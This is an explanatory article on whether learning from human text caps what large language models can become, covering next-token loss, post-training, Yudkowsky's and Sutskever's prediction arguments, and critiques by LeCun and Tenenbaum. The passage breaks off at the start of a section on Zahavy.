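# Does learning from human language limit what large language models can become?

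## What the question asks, and how language models learn

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Each model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the network by having it predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjusting the parameters to make its predictions more accurate. The network learns subjects such as French and chemistry from this text, without anyone programming them in.

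Some researchers expect language models to stop improving near the limit of what people know, or of what words can express, because the models get their knowledge from human writing. Others expect prediction, or the further training that developers now add, to take models past their human sources. Much of the disagreement depends on what the training rewards, which fairly simple mathematics can describe.

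### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. For example, "unthinkable" might be split into "un", "think" and "able". A typical vocabulary has between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network takes in a text and predicts the next word. A small adjustment to its parameters then raises the probability it would give to the actual next word in similar contexts. Pretraining repeats this step trillions of times. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares it to autocomplete.

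The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, after the words "She left the ice in the sun and it", a half-trained model might give 0.7 to "melted", 0.1 to "started", and spread the remaining 0.2 over all other tokens. The loss is then −ln 0.7, about 0.36, if the next token is "melted", and −ln 0.1, about 2.30, if it is "started". A network that had learned nothing and gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 whichever token came next. Developers track the average loss over many tokens.

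Suppose that 70% of the texts containing the phrase about the ice continue with "melted" and 30% with "started". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 averages 1.39, even though both models rate "melted" as more likely. No model can average below 0.61 on this phrase unless something earlier in the text indicates what sort of writer produced it. So the loss rewards matching what people write, and it rewards truth only as far as they write the truth. If most web pages repeat some mistake, the model with the lowest loss will repeat it in the same places.

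That is why people worry about a ceiling. It is also a reason for the opposite hope, because it takes a lot of knowledge about physics and people to work out what sort of person is writing and then predict a physicist's words as accurately as a schoolchild's.

Developers can forecast the loss well. According to Bowman, OpenAI predicted a key measure of GPT-4's performance by extrapolating from small models that together used about 0.1% of the final model's resources. Developers can't forecast abilities in the same way. Bowman also notes that a model may consistently fail at a task that a model five or ten times the scale, with the same kind of training, does well. Developers therefore can't tell from a smoothly falling loss whether a model is about to surpass the people who wrote its data, or whether it ever will.

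### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use. If a user asks it to write a letter to a landlord, it may well respond with more requests, because requests sometimes appear in lists. Users can get round this by starting a sentence whose natural continuation is the answer they want, such as "The translation of 'cat' in French is".

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. They usually begin with examples of good answers, which the model learns to predict just as it learned to predict web pages. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes some of them more likely and others less likely. In the older version, human raters choose between answers. This already departs from imitation, because people can often recognise a better summary than they could write.

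Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also removes the human rater. For example, a model might write sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer. A program compares the last line of each with the right answer and finds that four match. Training then changes the parameters to make the tokens in those four attempts more probable and the tokens in the other twelve less probable. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code against a set of tests. No person wrote the solutions, and a successful one need not resemble anything a person would write. But the network that produced them was first trained on human text, so researchers disagree about how far this method can lead.

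Developers now train models on much more than puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, describes a coding model built on a reasoning model. OpenAI had trained that reasoning model on "agentic" tasks, in which the model takes many steps and uses tools, in software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use.

A "reasoning model" writes out a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning in tokens, before it answers. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before answering 408. This helps partly because a standard network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps gives the model more computation before it answers and a place to keep intermediate results. Nobody designed GPT-3 to do this, and according to Bowman, researchers discovered this ability only several months after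 OpenAI had released the model widely. Developers later trained models to reason this way with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which makes chains that end in the right answer more likely.

### What the models of 2026 learn from

Language now makes up a smaller part of language models' training than it used to. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026), a theoretical paper on what can be learned from text, notes in passing that the most capable models no longer train on text alone.

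OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The text includes source code and synthetic data, which is training material produced by models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI also paid experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits reinforcement learning alongside pretraining.

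Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 similarly. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes training on public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by post-training. The *Training Data Summary* (2026) adds code, mathematical data, more than a billion images, and the prompts and human preferences used in reinforcement learning. "Trained on human language" fairly describes the foundation of these systems, but not their training as a whole.

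It is hard to tell how poor, because the disclosures give ranges with no upper limit, and we can't compare a billion images with ten trillion tokens without knowing how the training used each. Language also still seems central to these models. OpenAI used the audio and video partly as transcripts and captions, and it describes Astra as a "text-output model". Opus 5 also outputs only text.

Kosmos-1, an older and better documented Microsoft model, took in images as well as text but was trained to predict only text (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *Language Is Not All You Need*). A separate network turned each image into a short series of vectors, which went into the sequence between the text tokens. The model then learned by the usual next-token prediction on about 360 billion tokens, with only text tokens counting towards the loss. A photograph of a dog could therefore shape the model only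 by helping it predict the words around the photograph. OpenAI and Anthropic do not make clear in what they publish whether their models handle images this way.

Synthetic data raises a similar doubt. The models that write it learned from human text, so it is unclear whether the data adds new information or only rearranges what that text contained.

### Four meanings of "bottlenecked by human language"

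The claim that language models are bottlenecked by human language could mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is quite different.

Language models improve with more text, but people have written only so much of it. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner discusses the "data wall", the point at which pretraining can't grow further by adding new human text. Although he is optimistic about AI, he grants that progress would level off there without some new method. This argument is about the amount of text, and it leaves open how good a model can become by training on the text that exists.

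**A model cannot be more skilled than the writers.** This claim is about quality. If training rewards a model for writing what people would have written, then the best possible model trained on medical notes would seem to imitate doctors perfectly, including their misdiagnoses. Bowman rejects the claim because models learn from far more text than any person reads, and because reinforcement learning then trains them on something other than imitation. Only the first reason answers someone who thinks imitation limits a model's skill, since reinforcement learning, if it overcomes that limit, does so by adding a different kind of training.

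**Much of what people know was never written.** Few people have described how hard you can squeeze an egg before it breaks, and a description wouldn't teach the grip. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), an early plan for an AI that would learn mainly by communicating in language, conceded that this focus might hold the machine back in skills that people pick up by watching the world. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), a defence of language models against their critics, argues that text is enough for structural knowledge, but that acting in the world also takes motor skills and a link between those skills and words.

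**A model must think in words.** This objection concerns how the model works, regardless of what it learned from. A chain of thought consists of tokens, so perhaps a model can't reason its way to anything that is hard to express in tokens. One reason for caution is that the computation between one token and the next uses vectors of numbers rather than words. Bowman also warns that the reasoning a model writes out does not reliably match the process that produced its answer. Some researchers are trying to drop the words and let models do their intermediate reasoning in the vectors, an approach called latent reasoning.

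Any of these can be true while the other three are false. Finding another ten trillion tokens of good prose would end a shortage of text, but that prose would contain very little about how to grip an egg. Cameras and robot hands might supply that information, and the model could still reason in English sentences. A model with latent reasoning could reason without words and still be short of data. And a model could run out of text after it had already become better than its sources at most of what they wrote about.

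The answer also depends on whether the question is about base models or finished systems. A ceiling on skill could exist for base models and have no practical importance, because almost nobody uses a base model. A finished system that beats every human expert at something would not prove that predicting text produced that skill. People arguing about "LLMs" often switch between the two.

### "Language is all you need"

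The optimistic side of this debate has a slogan that comes mostly from people who reject it. It plays on the title of *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The original title was a narrow engineering claim. Language networks at the time were mostly recurrent, meaning they worked through a sentence in order and computed a summary at each word from the previous word's summary. Many also used attention, which lets a network draw directly on any earlier part of the text.

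Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Their model beat the best previous results on a standard English-to-German translation test by more than 2 points on BLEU, a score for translation quality, and took much less time to train. According to the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), training is faster because a transformer processes all the words at once, while a recurrent network can't process the thousandth word until it has finished the 999th. But a transformer has to compare every pair of positions, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

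Replacing "attention" with "language" produces a much larger claim, that learning from language, at sufficient scale, is enough for general intelligence. This claim has no experiment attached to it, and it seems to have no founding text and no well-known author who has defended it under that name. The phrase appears mainly in titles that deny it, and the denials differ. Huang and colleagues wanted to add perception but otherwise kept the transformer and next-token prediction. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) describes the industry's position as a bet that superhuman AI could emerge from patterns in language alone, and he doubts the method itself. Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* reports a similar complaint from the essayist Benjamin Riley, who says that AI companies are resting their hopes of human-level AI on language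 models.

People have made this bet in other words. *Building AGI Using Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that natural language encodes information about the entire world, so a language model must contain a world model (an internal representation of how things are arranged and how they change). It adds that somebody might build an early general intelligence by using that world model. *The Singleton Fallacy* comes close in a section titled "There is Nothing Outside the Text", but its concession about motor skills leaves it well short of claiming that language is enough for everything. "Language is all you need" is best read as a label for a bet that many people have partly made but few would fully endorse.

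Three positions have serious defenders. One is that learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, because predicting it well enough requires understanding whatever produced it. Tenenbaum and others reply that text leaves out things intelligence needs, and that more text won't supply them. Aschenbrenner thinks human text is only the first stage. In his view, base models already have abilities that they are too "hobbled" to use, and further training and tools can make those abilities usable.

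## The case that predicting human text has no human ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, argued in 2023 that predicting human text can take abilities its writers don't have. The model has to work out in advance which text a writer will produce, whereas the writer only has to produce some text. He was answering the view that a model trained to predict human writing learns to copy people, and so is unlikely to become better than they are.

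### Predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky's clearest example uses prime numbers. Suppose someone multiplies the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633, then types "8,633 = 89 × 97" on a web page. A model processes text from left to right, so it gets 8,633 first and has to predict 89. To do that reliably, it must factor 8,633, while the writer only had to multiply. A model that can predict only that some two-digit prime comes next might give each of the 21 candidates a probability of 1/21, for a loss of 3.04. A model that can factor the number has a loss close to zero.

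The gap between multiplying and factoring grows quickly with the size of the primes. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) makes the same point with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A simple program can write any number of correct lines like this by choosing the primes first. If factoring is as hard as most mathematicians believe, a next-token predictor will fail to complete them once the numbers are large enough.

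A lot of ordinary text is similar, because it reports something the writer had to find out. A chemist writes "the compound melted at 131 °C" after heating it and reading a thermometer. A reporter names the winner of an election after officials have counted the votes, and a programmer pastes in the output of a statistics package. None of these people could have reliably predicted what they wrote from the words before it, so their skill doesn't limit how well something else might predict it.

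Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. A pupil who thinks you add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms will write 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. To predict "2/5", a model has to detect the pupil's misconception, and it may also be able to give the right answer, 5/6. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play someone less clever than she is.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reached a similar conclusion in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. People's thoughts and feelings shape what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well must have learned something about how people think and feel. Sutskever thought you could then ask the model what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do. No such person has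 written anything, but a good enough model might extrapolate from the people who have. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

Others have drawn the stronger conclusion that predicting all human writing with arbitrarily high accuracy would take a superintelligence. They argue that "dogs are mammals" appears in more texts than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so a model of text is indirectly a model of the world. They may still grant that some knowledge is never written down, and that the written record may be consistent with several different worlds.

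### What the loss rewards

The mathematics supports part of this argument. Call the true probability of each possible continuation p(x), and the model's probability for it q(x). The model's average loss is then −Σ p(x) ln q(x), where the sum runs over all the continuations. As Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, set out, this splits into two parts:

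average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), which measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Both are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In the melting-ice example, the entropy is 0.61 nats. The overconfident model had an average loss of 1.39, so its divergence was the remaining 0.78.

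Training can't change the entropy, which is a property of the text. It can only reduce the divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The formula doesn't depend on how clever any author is. After "8,633 =" on a page of factorisations, the true distribution puts nearly all its weight on 89, because people who write such lines usually multiply correctly. A model that can't factor 8,633 has a positive divergence there, even if it is brilliant by human standards. Yudkowsky is therefore right that a model can keep lowering its loss by improving beyond the human level.

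The best possible predictor would still be far from omniscient. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains given the preceding text. If a story reads "she tossed a fair coin and it came up", the best predictor gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, and its average loss is 0.69 nats. By contrast, chemistry fixes the melting point of a named compound, so a good enough chemist could in principle work it out. Election results fall somewhere in between. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a model to foresee what the preceding text doesn't determine.

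### What a perfect predictor would write

To generate text, a program repeatedly picks the next token at random using the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. If those probabilities exactly match the true ones, the output has the same statistics as human writing, including its mistakes. Given the pupil's homework to continue, a perfect predictor writes the wrong answer, 2/5, even if it can work out the right one, 5/6.

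Cao and Vempala prove something close to this for recurrent networks, the design that transformers replaced. They consider a small network, called a checker here, that takes a passage and the next k tokens as input and outputs yes or no. The checker might test whether a sentence is grammatical or a calculation is correct. If it outputs yes more often for real text than for the model's text, its outputs can be used to adjust the model's probabilities and reduce the loss. If the two rates differ by a, the loss can be reduced by at least a²/(4k) nats per token. For a difference of 10 percentage points over 20 tokens, that is about 0.0001 nats per token.

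In one training procedure, developers train slightly larger and larger networks until the extra size barely reduces the loss. At that point, no checker below a certain size can reliably tell the model's output from the training text, because any checker that could do so could be used to reduce the loss further.

Cao and Vempala offer this as an explanation of why models write coherently. It also implies a kind of ceiling, since a model that satisfies the theorem calculates only about as accurately as the people who wrote its training text. If 90% of the short calculations in that text are correct, about 90% of the model's will be too. Otherwise, an arithmetic checker could distinguish the model's text from the training text.

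But writing like people can take superhuman ability. A perfect predictor would write a chemistry paper that looked like any other, with melting points as accurate as those chemists publish, without doing the experiments. It would also complete "8,633 =" with "89 × 97". In such cases, people wrote the question first and then an answer they had got by other means, so the predictor's ordinary output would show abilities that the writers lacked.

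This doesn't work for questions that nobody has answered. Human writing about an unsolved problem in mathematics consists of partial results, failed attempts and the occasional false proof, so a perfect predictor would mostly produce the same. Sutskever's suggestion of asking for the work of an imaginary genius has the same problem, because most existing text about people far cleverer than anyone alive is fiction, written by people no cleverer than anyone else. Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, notes that if a text begins to describe a radically new science, it is most likely fiction or a mistake, so a good predictor will continue the fiction.

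So Sutskever may be right about what the model has learned but too hopeful that asking will elicit it. Developers can try to draw out such knowledge with further training, but that training goes beyond predicting text.

### Why training may not reach the hard parts

The formula describes the best possible predictor. It doesn't show how much a real network gains by getting closer to that predictor, and for the most striking examples the gain is tiny.

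Suppose that lines like the factoring one, but with much larger primes, occur once in every billion tokens. A model that can't factor might give the right continuation a probability of about two in a billion, for a loss of 20 nats, while a model that can factor would have a loss near zero. Learning to factor would then save 20 nats per billion tokens, or 0.00000002 nats per token. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that increasing a model from 162 million to 405 million parameters reduced its loss on English text from 3.08 to 2.88, an improvement ten million times larger. A network with limited capacity will therefore reduce its loss far more by learning more common patterns.

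Defenders of the predictor argument can reply that factoring is only an illustration. Text contains many kinds of difficult token, and a network doesn't need a separate ability for each. If the same knowledge of chemistry helps predict melting points, reaction yields and the smell of solvents, the small gains add up. This is a reasonable defence for broad abilities such as reasoning or scientific knowledge, but a much weaker one for factoring, which helps predict very little else.

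Papadopoulos and colleagues tried the factoring example on real networks and found that rarity isn't the only obstacle. They generated 100 million lines, each containing two primes below 100,000 followed by their product. One network with the GPT-2 Medium design (about 400 million parameters) read the lines from left to right, so the primes came first. An identical network read them from right to left, so the product came first and the network then had to predict the larger prime.

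The product determines both primes, so a perfect predictor that had seen the product would have a loss of zero on them. The network reading from right to left had a loss of 8.41 nats on the larger prime. Ignoring the product would have given a loss of 8.98, so using it reduced the loss by only 0.57 nats, less than one bit. Once the network had seen the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.02. The network reading from left to right did much better at multiplication than the other network did at factoring, but it still had a loss of 4.55 on the product, where zero was possible.

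Here the difficult tokens appeared in every line, so a network that learned to factor would have greatly reduced its loss. Training still didn't produce the ability, even though an ordinary computer can do the task easily by trying all 9,592 primes below 100,000. This network was small by current standards and had to answer without writing out any steps, so a modern reasoning model might do much better. But the experiment shows that training can fail to produce an ability even when that ability would greatly reduce the loss.

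### How close can real models get?

Most of the serious objections to the predictor argument accept its premise. The forum post *Quick thoughts on language models* grants that the limit of next-token prediction is far superhuman, and objects only that it isn't clear whether scaling up current methods would come close to it. A perfect predictor might need more text than exists, or more computation than anyone could supply.

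Even Cao and Vempala's encouraging theorem has this problem. It guarantees a network of reasonable size, but the running time allowed by the proof grows faster than exponentially with the number of tokens the checker looks at. The proof therefore allows the network to perform computations that no real computer could finish.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows that next-token prediction is equivalent only to a restricted kind of compression, called monotone. Unrestricted compression can do better if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that they do. Researchers often treat prediction and compression as the same thing, because a model that predicts a text well can be used to store it in fewer bits. Sutskever relies on this connection when he argues that compressing the statistics of text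 requires understanding the world behind them.

The line about 8,633 roughly shows why. A compression program that can read the whole line first could store 89 and 97 and have the reader's computer multiply them. A next-token predictor has to predict 8,633 before it sees either prime. With large enough primes, then, a text can have a short description that no practical next-token predictor can use.

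*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited computation can lead a model trained to match its data to learn more structure than the process that generated the data contains, contrary to a common assumption. It uses the example of the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by running the rules. An observer with less has to find shortcuts, such as learning that certain patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid and interact in regular ways. Gliders aren't part of the rules, so this observer ends up with a more complex program than the one that produced the data.

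Finzi and colleagues measure this kind of learned structure with a quantity they call epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed computing budget. They also say that a network can reuse structures it learned from one kind of data on quite different data, which supports the idea that the gains from many rare tokens might add up.

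This result refutes the claim that it is mathematically impossible for a model to contain more than its source. It is much weaker evidence about human text. The Game of Life is a tiny program with complicated behavior, and a model learns about gliders mostly to make up for not being able to run the program. People are already complicated, and a model could learn useful shortcuts for predicting them yet still predict them less accurately than a perfect predictor would, and write no better than they do.

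### Do language models naturally stop near human level?

Cotton-Barratt makes the best-developed opposing case. He argues that base models, which he calls foundation models, naturally scale to something near human level because they emulate what people write. He thinks the rapid progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came from getting closer to human writing, so it's a mistake to extend that trend far beyond human level. He expects models to go further only with other methods, such as further training on particular tasks or software that organises many calls to a model.

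He accepts the mathematics, and grants that an ideal predictor of everything people write, or might have written if events had gone slightly differently, would probably contain knowledge about the world that humanity doesn't have. His doubts are about the models people can build, which learn from a finite amount of text, can't simulate the world in detail, and do only a limited amount of computation for each token. He thinks they capture a slightly degraded version of what an ideal learner could get from the text.

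One commenter replied that the limit of predicting human text is superintelligence. The commenter added that the training data also includes text no human composed, such as the numerical output of statistics programs, and that just predicting this text would make a model superhuman in some areas. Cotton-Barratt answered that he had meant that progress would depart from the trend near human level, because its main source would run out and the replacements would probably be slower. He had never meant that scaled-up models would do nothing superhuman. Another reader observed that a network trained on a weather station's readings would reach a level of accuracy that had little to do with how well people predict them.

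These replies suggest that the answer depends on where the text came from. When people write out their own reasoning, predicting the text better mostly means modelling that reasoning better, and the gains from surpassing it come from rare and difficult tokens. Cotton-Barratt's expectation of a slowdown is plausible for such text. Human skill is not a special point on the scale of predictive ability when the text records measurements, events or the output of machines. Progress since 2023 can't easily settle the question, because developers have added so much other training to prediction.

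Yudkowsky also made the bolder claim that the task GPT models are trained on is harder than being a human. One of his critics objected that human brains also face a prediction task with no ceiling. Brains predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything about the observable universe. The physicists who discovered the Higgs boson used their brains to predict the results of enormous numbers of particle collisions. But this doesn't mean human intelligence is unlimited. We can infer little about how well a system will do at a task from the fact that the task is open-ended, because performance depends on the system's data, design and computing resources.

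The same critic questioned the comparison with an actress. A predictor with limited resources won't use many of them on errors that are close to random, since the gain in accuracy would be too small to justify it. The most efficient way to predict systematic errors may be to reproduce the process that causes them. If so, a model might predict the pupil's 2/5 by learning to add fractions the way the pupil does, and imitation would be part of how it works after all.

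Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the idea that learning to imitate human text can't make a model smarter than the people who wrote it. His critic agreed that this idea is wrong. They still disagreed about how much we can learn about a limited system from the fact that its task is unlimited.

In 2023, Sutskever thought that the existing approach would go very far but probably wouldn't be the final form of general AI. In November 2025, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said an age of research would follow (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). These remarks don't contradict his claim that predicting text well enough requires understanding the world. But if models generalise so much worse than people, more scale and more text may not be enough for them to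 predict that well.

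## The case that text leaves out what intelligence needs

If models generalise as badly as Sutskever says, the reason may be that people learn from something text doesn't contain. The researchers who think so disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, thinks it is the enormous amount of data that reaches us through our senses. Tenenbaum thinks it is the ability to model the world, which infants and animals have before they have any language. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), argues that language models can't invent new basic principles because they can't imagine physical experience. The programmer Steve Newman, in *Process vs. Product* (2023), points out that published text shows finished work but not how people produced it.

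### As much data as a four-year-old

LeCun's best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported a new version of it in November 2026. LeCun takes 20 to 30 trillion tokens to be nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, and counts three bytes for each token:

20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry two megabytes per second:

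16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that a child who can't read has taken in about 100 terabytes of raw data through the eyes alone, roughly as much as the largest language models get from pretraining. Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* (2026) that LeCun bases the visual rate on about a million nerve fibres per eye, each carrying about one byte per second. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

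LeCun's earlier figures were very different. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he counts 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. He puts the visual rate at 20 megabytes per second, which gives the child about 1,000 terabytes, 50 times as much. With the 2026 figures the two amounts are roughly equal, yet LeCun draws the same conclusion, so it can't depend much on the number of bytes.

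Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote *AI and the limits of language* (2022) after a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. They blamed the shallowness of such systems on the limits of language rather than on the AI. People and animals learn to get around in the world by doing it, and this know-how is older and more basic than speech. Writers can leave most of it out, such as how to grip an egg, because their readers already have it. A model trained only on sentences would therefore learn what people needed to tell each other but miss much of what they could take for granted.

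The arithmetic is the weakest part of the case, because the number of bytes someone receives is a poor measure of how much they learn. At LeCun's rate, a child who looks at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, or about 18,000 novels at three bytes per token. Most of what the eyes send to the brain has barely changed from a moment earlier. Video is just as repetitive, which is why streaming services can shrink it to less than 1% of its original size. Text is much less repetitive, and it also condenses what other people have found out. For example, one line in a chemistry book gives the melting point of tungsten, which nobody could learn from four years of everyday visual experience.

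LeCun's supporters can answer some of this. The eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells but only about a million nerve fibres leading out of it, so his figure describes the signal after the eye has removed a lot of repetition. A system that learns by prediction also needs some repetition, because pure noise contains nothing to learn. The important quantity is how much learnable structure the data contains, which Finzi and colleagues tried to measure with epiplexity. LeCun's calculation doesn't estimate that for either the child or the model.

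People blind from birth are stronger evidence against the claim about quantity. They receive almost none of the 115 terabytes of visual data, yet they grow up to reason as well as anyone else, so human intelligence can't require that much. But blind children still handle objects, bump into furniture and hear where sounds come from, so their example doesn't show that a mind could develop without senses or a body.

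Developers can also give models video. OpenAI used a million or more hours of it for GPT-6 Astra, which is over 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, although some of that video reached the model only as text.

LeCun's favourite example, driving, suggests that the data may not be the main problem. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves anywhere, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, he wrote, while Musk has billions of hours of training data. Other users objected that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and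 that self-driving cars already carry paying customers. But if LeCun is right about driving, billions of hours of data from the physical world haven't been enough either, and the fault would lie in how machines learn, whether or not they learn from language.

### Predicting the world instead of the next word

LeCun does want to change how machines learn. In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he called language models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown*, 2026). He had left Meta to found AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). AMI is building world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

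The approach grew out of work LeCun did at Meta. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes it as a form of self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting one part of its data from another, as language models do. Unlike language models, LeCun's design, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), predicts a summary of the missing data instead of the data itself. Given a video, it first converts each part into vectors that summarise it, and then predicts the vectors of the missing part. Training can therefore drop details that are impossible to predict and keep the predictable ones. If a ball rolls behind a sofa while a curtain moves in the wind, JEPA can ignore the folds of the curtain and predict where the ball will come out, whereas a system that had to predict every pixel would waste effort on the folds. A system of this kind can plan by predicting the result of each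 action it might take and choosing the one that gets closest to its goal.

AMI's approach changes both the data and the training objective. If its models succeed, it will be hard to tell how much of the success comes from video and how much from no longer predicting every detail.

### World models before words

Tenenbaum agrees that intelligence depends on world models, but he doubts that a system can get them just by watching. In his account, brains are built to make these models from the start, rather than acquiring them simply by learning to predict images, speech or other sensory data. He says this is why animals can learn so much from little data. A mouse has a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours and no text to learn from, but it still works out how to move itself and the objects around it to get what it wants. Children can do this before they talk, and language then greatly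 speeds up their learning by letting them draw on what other people know.

Tenenbaum isn't surprised that systems built from patterns in language have such uneven abilities. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored as well as the top 0.1% of American high school students on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, but couldn't play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, in December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. He also cites a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues of models trained on images as well as text. The models could name the colours of stacked blocks in a picture, but they struggled to match people's judgments about whether the stack would fall.

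This evidence shows that the models don't think as people do, but not that text is the reason, since the models that struggled with the blocks had also learned from images. Particular failures also disappear quickly as models improve, although the two contests suggest that new ones keep turning up.

In Tenenbaum's alternative, the language model only translates a description of a situation into a probabilistic program, and the program does the reasoning. A probabilistic program is code that describes how a situation could have come about, with random choices for whatever is uncertain. To answer a question, a computer can run the program many times, keep the runs that fit the known facts, and count how often each answer comes up.

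In one experiment, Tenenbaum and three colleagues gave a system written descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and asked whether a bump to the table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. A language model translated each description into code for a simulated table, and the system then simulated the bump. Its answers, averaged over a few translations and simulations, matched people's judgments almost as well as those of an earlier system that worked from pictures.

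Researchers had written at least part of the world model for that experiment. Nobody writes one for a child, so Tenenbaum's group is now trying to have the system write its own. Their "model synthesis architecture" builds a small program for each new situation, containing only what might matter there. The prototype works on problems about team sports, such as judging a canoeist's strength from the results of several races. A language model first turns each result and question into a line of code. It then writes relevant background knowledge in plain English, for example that strength varies between athletes and that stronger ones probably try harder. Finally, it turns all of this into a complete program, which calculates the answer.

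A simplified example shows what the program contributes. Suppose that each canoeist is equally likely to be strong or weak, that a strong one always beats a weak one, and that a race between equals is a coin toss. Sam beats Val. There were four equally likely combinations before the race. If Sam is strong and Val is weak, Sam was certain to win. If they are equally strong or equally weak, he had an even chance, and if he is weak and she is strong, he couldn't have won. The probability that Sam is strong is now

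(1/4 + 1/8) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 3/4

Then we learn that Val had a stomach virus and would have raced like a weak canoeist whatever her usual strength. Sam's win is now less impressive, so the probability falls to 2/3.

Tenenbaum's group tested this kind of surprise. They asked some people to invent new facts that might affect a match, such as an illness or an energy drink, and gave these facts to the system and to other people. The system's judgments were much closer to people's than were those of a language model reasoning only in words. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and says it is an open question whether the brain works like this. The tests measure how closely the system's judgments match people's, not how often they are correct.

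The prototype does not clearly support the claim that text leaves out what intelligence needs. Its language model has to know that a stomach virus makes someone paddle worse, and it learned such things mostly from text. The model lacked a reliable way to combine these facts, which the program supplied. A reasoning model with a coding tool can also write and run such a program. Tenenbaum would object that this still makes language the source of the thinking and everything else a tool. He thinks this is backward, and wants language to be a tool for a system that is already rational. The two designs differ, but they might end up with similar abilities.

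### Einstein without an error to correct

Zahavy thinks language models are already good at learning patterns and are quickly getting better at following arguments, but he denies that they can come up with new axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. He explains the difference using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds.

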